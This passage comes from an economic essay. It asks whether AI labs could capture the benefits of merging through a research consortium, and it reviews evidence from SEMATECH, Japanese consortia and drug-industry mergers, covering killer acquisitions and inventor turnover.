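If one company has 60 patents on printing circuits and 80 on etching, and another has 80 on printing and 60 on etching, their similarity is (4,800 + 4,800) ÷ 10,000 = 0.96. Two companies with no fields in common score zero. The study measured competition as the share of a company's product markets in which it met the other members. It also surveyed research managers about how basic or applied each project was.

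Consortia did better when members worked on similar technologies and worse when they sold competing products, though the evidence on competition was weaker. In one of the paper's calculations, an increase of one standard deviation in technological similarity raised American patents in the consortium's field by about 14%, while the same increase in competition lowered them by about 8%. Consortia that did more basic research also did better. How centrally a consortium was run had no clear effect, and neither did its budget in several tests.

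*Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1998), an earlier study of the same programme, found that participating companies often spent more on research and got more out of it. Joining a consortium therefore doesn't always lead companies to spend less on research, as SEMATECH's members seem to have done.

AI labs would only partly meet these standards. The leading labs use very similar methods, so they could easily apply each other's results. But they also sell similar products to the same customers. A consortium would therefore probably work best on things all the labs need but do not compete on.

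### What AI labs could pool without merging

The closest AI equivalents of chipmaking machines are evaluation, infrastructure software and perhaps chips.

**Evaluation.** Every lab needs tests hard enough for its newest models. A consortium could pay for one large set and keep it secret, so no lab could train on the answers. Using a common test would reveal little about how a lab trains its models. Labs would still want private tests for skills they hoped to be the first to sell.

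Rival companies already share some infrastructure software. Since 2022, PyTorch, which many researchers use to build models, has belonged to a foundation whose founding members include Meta, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, AMD and Nvidia. Labs may be less willing to share the software that keeps their largest clusters running, because a lab that wastes less computing time can train more on the same budget.

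Labs could jointly fund a new chip supplier or agree on standards for connecting different companies' chips. Google would be less likely to give away its TPU designs, which are one of its main advantages.

Since SEMATECH, chipmakers have successfully cooperated on another technology they all needed. In 1997, Intel, Motorola and AMD led a group that hired three government laboratories to develop extreme ultraviolet lithography, a way of printing much finer circuits (Schacht and McLoughlin, 1998, *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology*). Manufacturers now use it to make the most advanced AI chips. But it did not reach mass production until about 2019, so a similar project would not speed up AI progress in the next few years.

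### How much of the gain from merging this would capture

A consortium would not produce bigger training runs. If the five American labs each lent it a tenth of the chips they had at the end of 2025, it would have about 613,000 H100-equivalents, about as many as xAI had and a third as many as OpenAI had. The labs would also keep training competing models, so they would still duplicate each other's final runs.

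A consortium could capture some of the gain from sharing research. In the earlier example of four equal labs that already benefit from half of each other's work, merging makes progress 26% faster (with λ, the exponent on research labour, at 0.5). Suppose that the labs instead stay separate but fully share a fraction *c* of their research. Each then benefits from 0.5 + 0.5*c* of its rivals' work, and the pace of progress rises by a factor of

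((1 + 3(0.5 + 0.5*c*)) ÷ 2.5)^0.5

| Share of research pooled (*c*) | Faster progress | Share of the merger's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 11% |
| 20% | 6% | 22% |
| 50% | 14% | 53% |
| 100% | 26% | 100% |

SEMATECH's budget was about a tenth of what six of its members spent on research, so a consortium of that size would be in the top row at best. The gain could be larger if labs pooled research that now spreads slowly between them, such as work on infrastructure software. If rivals currently benefit from half of each other's research overall, but only a fifth of each other's work on shared inputs, pooling a fifth of all research would make progress 9% faster instead of 6%.

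These figures are based on the assumption that labs spend whatever they save on new research. SEMATECH's members seem to have kept much of what they saved. If so, the consortium made research cheaper but did not necessarily speed up progress. AI labs would probably reinvest more, since they are short of chips and experienced researchers and could immediately move both to other projects.

A 6% gain adds about three weeks of research progress a year, compared with about three months for a full merger. But the labs could get it while keeping their separate research programmes, and without choosing a single codebase, replacing their employees' shares or agreeing on who should run everything. A consortium still takes time to organise. SEMATECH spent most of its first two years setting itself up, and three of its members disagreed with its choice of work even after it had found something useful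 to do.

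## What mergers do to research output: the drug industry

Drug companies merge so often that economists can compare many merged companies with similar ones that stayed separate. With a single merger, such as Google's or ICL's, nobody can know how the companies would have done apart. Drug research is also unusually easy to measure. A company usually patents a promising compound before testing it on people, so patents are a measure of early research. Databases record each drug's progress through three phases of trials until the company launches it or gives up.

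Most of these studies suggest that merged companies do less research than similar companies and get fewer patents from it. Some of the likely reasons depend on the profit motive, which a state project might lack, while others would affect any merged organisation.

### Why a decline after a merger proves little

Drug companies often merge because their research is going badly. *Mergers and acquisitions in the pharmaceutical and biotech industries* (Danzon, Epstein and Nicholson, 2007) studied 383 companies between 1988 and 2001. Large companies tended to merge when their patents were about to expire and they had gaps in their pipeline of new drugs. Small ones tended to sell themselves when they were in financial trouble.

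Such companies would probably have declined anyway. If a company's patents are falling by 10% a year and it merges without changing its research, three years later it will get 27% fewer patents a year than before the merger, even though the merger did no harm.

One remedy is to compare merged companies with unmerged ones that were just as likely to merge. Economists estimate that likelihood, called a propensity score, from data such as a company's cash, sales and marketed drugs. But this corrects only for problems that show up in the data. If managers merge because they privately know that their best drug is failing, some of the decline will still look like an effect of the merger.

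Failed mergers can help separate a merger's effect on research from the effects of companies' hidden reasons for merging. In *Corporate Innovations and Mergers and Acquisitions*, Bena and Li (2013) compared merged companies with companies whose bids were withdrawn for reasons unrelated to their research. Both groups wanted to merge, so they probably had similar hidden reasons. If, for example, patents fell from 100 to 80 at merged pairs and from 100 to 85 at pairs whose bids failed, the merger would account for only five of the 20 lost patents. The method is imperfect because a failed bid can also unsettle researchers.

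### Merged companies and their rivals

After adjusting for how likely each company was to merge, Danzon and colleagues found that research spending at large merged companies changed about as much as at similar companies that had not merged. Small merged companies increased their research spending more slowly than similar companies, perhaps because integration used up cash.

Two later studies found larger effects. *Mergers and innovation in big pharma* (Ornaghi, 2009) compared merged companies with a matched group and found that the merged companies did worse on average. *How mergers affect innovation* (Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale, 2019) also used matching and found that patents and research spending fell substantially at both the merged companies and their rivals. The percentages below come from *Acquisitions, inventors’ turnover, and innovation* (Ornaghi and Cassi, 2026).

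| Study | Mergers | Research spending | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ornaghi | 27, from 1988 to 2004 | Down 5–10% | Down 10–20% |
| Haucap and colleagues | 65, from 1991 to 2007 | Down about 20% | Down about 30% |

The timing of the measurements may explain part of the disagreement with Danzon and colleagues. They measured growth from the first year after a merger to the second, and from the second to the third, so a company that cut research by 10% in the merger year and then grew as fast as its competitors would look unharmed. In the working paper behind the 2009 article, *Mergers and Innovation*, Ornaghi includes the merger year for this reason. Doing so requires pre-merger data on both companies, which leaves fewer cases.

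Patents fell by more than spending in both studies, which suggests that budget cuts were not the only cause. Companies normally cut their least promising projects first, so patents should fall by less than spending. With the exponent of 0.5 used earlier for research labour, a 20% cut in effort would lower output by only 11%, compared with the 30% fall in patents. However, early research takes only 15–30% of a large drug company's research budget, and most of the rest pays for trials, so the companies may have cut early research by a much larger percentage than their total research budgets.

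More surprisingly, rivals' patents and research spending fell by more than 20% within four years, according to Fierce Pharma. Competitors may relax when one of them disappears, or the merged company may become so strong in some fields that others stop trying to beat it. Another possibility is that good ideas were running out in those fields, which would have hurt every company and encouraged some to merge.

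Share prices offer some support for the first explanation. In *Evaluating Mergers in the Presence of Dynamic Competition Using Impacts on Rivals*, Filson, Olfati and Radoniqi found that when investors thought a large drug merger was good for rivals, the merged company's research intensity tended to be lower afterwards, as one would expect if investors foresaw weaker competition.

### The evidence that mergers help

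Two consultants, Michael Ringel and Michael Choy, however, argued in 2017 that more mergers would encourage the development of new drugs. According to RT Magazine, they examined large drug mergers since 2001 and measured research productivity as the value of newly approved drugs relative to what companies put into research.

Their measure includes drug quality, which patent counts leave out. But productivity can rise while output falls. If a merged company spends 20% less on research and produces drugs worth 10% less in total, its productivity rises by 12.5% (0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125). Shareholders might welcome that, even though the new drugs would be fewer or less valuable.

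More recent evidence also points to a benefit. *An empirical study of the impact of mergers and acquisitions* (2025), by Al-Chanati, Cattivelli and colleagues at the consultancy Cornerstone Research, reports a large positive association between mergers and drug launches. Large companies can pay for late trials and have experience of getting drugs approved, so the effect may be real. But selection could produce the same result, because companies prefer to buy drugs that already look likely to succeed. Bonaime and Wang (2022) found that mergers led to more changes in labelling and manufacturing but not to more approvals of new drugs.

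Even if mergers do help drugs reach the market, that would be better evidence that they help finish products than that they help make discoveries. The AI equivalent of a company that benefits this way would be a small lab with a good method and too little compute to use it. Cursor before its deal with SpaceX fits that description much better than OpenAI or Anthropic does.

Bena and Li provide the best evidence of gains in research itself. Their data cover mergers from 1984 to 2006 and are not limited to drug companies. They found that buyers produced more patents after a merger if their technology was already linked to that of the company they bought. *Interfirm inventor collaboration and pathbreaking innovation* describes one way this could happen, in which inventors from the two companies form teams that were not possible before.

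Ornaghi did not find the same benefit at large drug companies. Companies with similar technology were more likely to merge, but their research did no better afterwards, and in the working paper it did worse. One possible reason is that large drug companies with similar technology often sell competing drugs. The Japanese research consortia also did worse when their members sold competing products, as the leading AI labs do.

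### Buying a rival's project to end it

Some companies buy a competing project to stop it. In the early 2000s the American company Questcor had a monopoly with Acthar, a hormone drug for infantile spasms and other rare conditions. Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, later entered development for the American market. Questcor bought the US rights to Synacthen in 2013 and did not develop it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, accused Questcor of buying the rights to protect its monopoly.

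In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Cunningham, Ederer and Ma tested how common this is by following 16,015 drug projects that 4,637 companies started between 1989 and 2010. They counted a project as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same condition in the same way. In a typical year after the purchase, 13.4% of overlapping projects showed signs of development, compared with 17.5% of other purchased projects. Overlapping projects were therefore 23.4% less likely to be developed.

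The two groups of projects had developed at similar rates before the purchases, so the overlapping projects were apparently not already failing. The effect was larger when the acquired company had only one drug, which makes it unlikely that buyers were just keeping the best of several. Buyers mostly ended projects immediately instead of slowing them down.

To estimate how many purchases were meant to end a project, Cunningham and colleagues supposed that a fraction *n* of overlapping projects had no chance of development after the purchase, and that the rest did as well as other purchased projects. Then

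(1 − *n*) × 17.5% = 13.4%

which gives *n* = 23.4%. Overlapping projects made up 22.7% of those that companies bought, so about 5.3% of purchases were "killer acquisitions". With a different assumption about the remaining projects, the share rises to 7.4%.

These purchases greatly affect particular drugs but have less effect on the industry as a whole. If overlapping projects had been developed as often as projects nobody bought, about 4% more projects would have been in active development, or 13 more a year.

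Overlap reduced the chance of development by 36% in markets with few existing drugs, but had no clear effect in more crowded markets. A company gains little from stopping one competitor if several others still sell similar drugs.

### What happens to the researchers

Ornaghi and Cassi used patents to track individual inventors across 513 acquisitions of drug companies between 1988 and 2015. They compared inventors at the acquired companies with inventors elsewhere who had similar careers. Acquisitions were associated with a rise of 12 to 19 percentage points in the share of inventors who moved to another company, and a rise of 8 to 17 points in the share who stopped patenting altogether.

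Acquisitions also affected the best inventors. They were normally about 18 percentage points less likely than their colleagues to stop patenting within five years of their first patent, but this advantage disappeared when another company bought their employer. Buyers therefore seem to lose strong researchers as well as weaker ones. After Glaxo bought Wellcome in the 1990s, for example, it closed Wellcome's main British laboratory, which had 1,500 scientists and other staff, and reportedly lost more talent than it had expected.

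The table shows the average number of patents per inventor. The second figure in each pair is for similar inventors at companies that nobody bought.

| Inventors at purchased companies | First three years | Next two years |
|---|---|---|
| All who stayed | 2.13 vs 3.05 | 1.10 vs 1.15 |
| Stayed and worked with the buyer's inventors | 2.94 vs 3.29 | 1.49 vs 1.25 |
| Stayed but did not work with them | 1.07 vs 2.72 | 0.59 vs 1.01 |
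| Moved to another company | 0.75 vs 2.71 | 0.76 vs 1.01 |

Inventors who stayed produced 30% fewer patents than their counterparts for three years, then almost caught up. Those who worked with the buyer's inventors fell behind much less at first and were ahead by the fourth and fifth years. This pattern suggests disruption followed by a gain from combined knowledge, though the benefit of working together is probably smaller than it appears in the table. These inventors were already more productive before the purchase, and someone who files many patents is more likely to share at least one with a new colleague.

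Patent records also don't show exactly when an inventor changed companies. If someone's consecutive patents list different employers, the move could have come before or after the purchase, so Ornaghi and Cassi don't claim that purchases caused the departures. An inventor who stops patenting may have retired, become a manager or found nothing new, and the records don't show which.

Estimates of how many inventors leave after an acquisition vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues reported that 78% went elsewhere rather than moving to the buyer, a figure Ornaghi and Cassi consider improbably high. In their own data, 27% of inventors at purchased companies had a different employer by their next patent, compared with 14% at other companies.

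Other industries show similar losses. Kim (2020) and Ng and Stuart (2022), both cited by Ornaghi and Cassi, studied American technology start-ups and found that people who joined a company through an acquisition were more likely to leave than its regular hires. The difference was greatest for senior, well-educated and highly paid employees. But Hussinger (2007) found that key inventors were more likely to stay.

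Research on chip companies suggests some reasons why productivity falls. Kapoor and Lim (2007), in *The impact of acquisitions on the productivity of inventors at semiconductor firms*, found that inventors at acquired companies became less productive than those at companies that had not been bought, and that their productivity converged with that of the buyer's inventors. They attribute the loss partly to weaker incentives. An inventor at a small company may own shares whose value depends on the next invention, but at a large company one inventor's work hardly affects the share price.

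Paruchuri, Nerkar and Hambrick (2006), in *Acquisition integration and productivity losses in the technical core*, studied 3,933 inventors whose drug companies had been acquired. Integrating the companies did the most damage to the work of inventors who lost the most status and were no longer central to the combined company's research.

### Which effects a merged AI project would share

Ornaghi's working paper has a model that helps to separate effects that depend on profit from those that do not. In a slightly simplified form, a company's patents are:

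patents = θ × R^a × Z^b

R is research spending, Z is the company's knowledge, and θ (theta) reflects how often its projects succeed. The exponents *a* and *b* show how strongly output depends on spending and on knowledge. The company chooses the level of spending that earns the most profit:

R = (*a* × V × θ × Z^b ÷ C)^(1/(1 − *a*))

A merger can disrupt a drug company's research projects. It can also hurt research if scientists leave, or help if they learn from each other. Removing a competitor can change the revenue the company expects from a patent. The merger can also use up cash that would have paid for research, which raises the company's cost of funding.

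A state project's budget would come from Congress, so V and C would matter much less, but θ and Z would matter just as much. Suppose *a* is 0.5 and disruption lowers θ by 10%. A company would cut its research spending by 19% in response, and its patents would also fall by 19%. A project with a fixed budget would lose only 10% of its output. Part of the decline at merged drug companies may therefore come from managers' response to disruption, which a government could avoid by keeping the budget steady.

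The effect of weaker competition is harder to predict. A company with fewer rivals is more likely to win a patent race, which raises V, but a company that already dominates a market gains less from a new product that replaces its old one, which lowers V. The drug results suggest that a few outside competitors can remove much of the incentive to suppress a new product. A state project would have no sales to protect, and Chinese labs a few months behind would still put it under pressure. But that pressure would have to come from politicians who feared falling behind, because the project would not lose revenue directly.

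A government would have no reason to take over a lab just to protect another product's profits, so killer acquisitions in the strict sense should not occur in a government-led AI merger. The merged project would still close overlapping work, because ending duplication is one of the reasons for merging, but managers could mistake different approaches to the same problem for duplicates. Leaders could also favour their own teams' projects to protect their budgets and reputations.

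Disruption and the loss of key staff would carry over most directly. Suppose three labs join a fourth of equal size, lose 15% of their researchers, and get 30% less from those who stay, in line with Ornaghi and Cassi's figures for the first three years. Each joining lab then contributes 0.85 × 0.70 = 0.595 of its former research labour, and the project has 1 + 3 × 0.595 = 2.8 labs' worth instead of four. In the earlier example, in which labs already benefit from half of each other's research, merging four labs raised the pace of progress by 26%. With these losses, the gain falls to

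(2.8 ÷ 2.5)^0.5 = 1.06

or about 6%. This may still be optimistic, since it assumes that the fourth lab loses nothing, while Google's merger was followed by departures from both of its labs.

Other differences from past mergers would reduce the damage to research. Researchers who left a merged project could not move to another leading American lab, though they could start a company, go abroad or leave the field. AI systems already do part of the research, and a change of ownership would not affect their output unless it disrupted the people directing them. Pay is a greater concern, because a government that replaced researchers' shares in OpenAI or Anthropic with fixed salaries would weaken their incentives more than most acquisitions by drug or chip companies do.

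Gains from combined knowledge don't depend on profit. Kapoor and Lim found that inventors did better when the two companies had similar routines and moderately similar skills, and when the purchased company was large relative to the buyer. AI labs are close enough in size to meet the last condition, but their researchers' skills may overlap more than is ideal, and their codebases and ways of working differ. In the drug industry, inventors who worked with new colleagues moved ahead only after three years. Many AI experiments take days or weeks, so the disruption and any gain from working together would probably come sooner.
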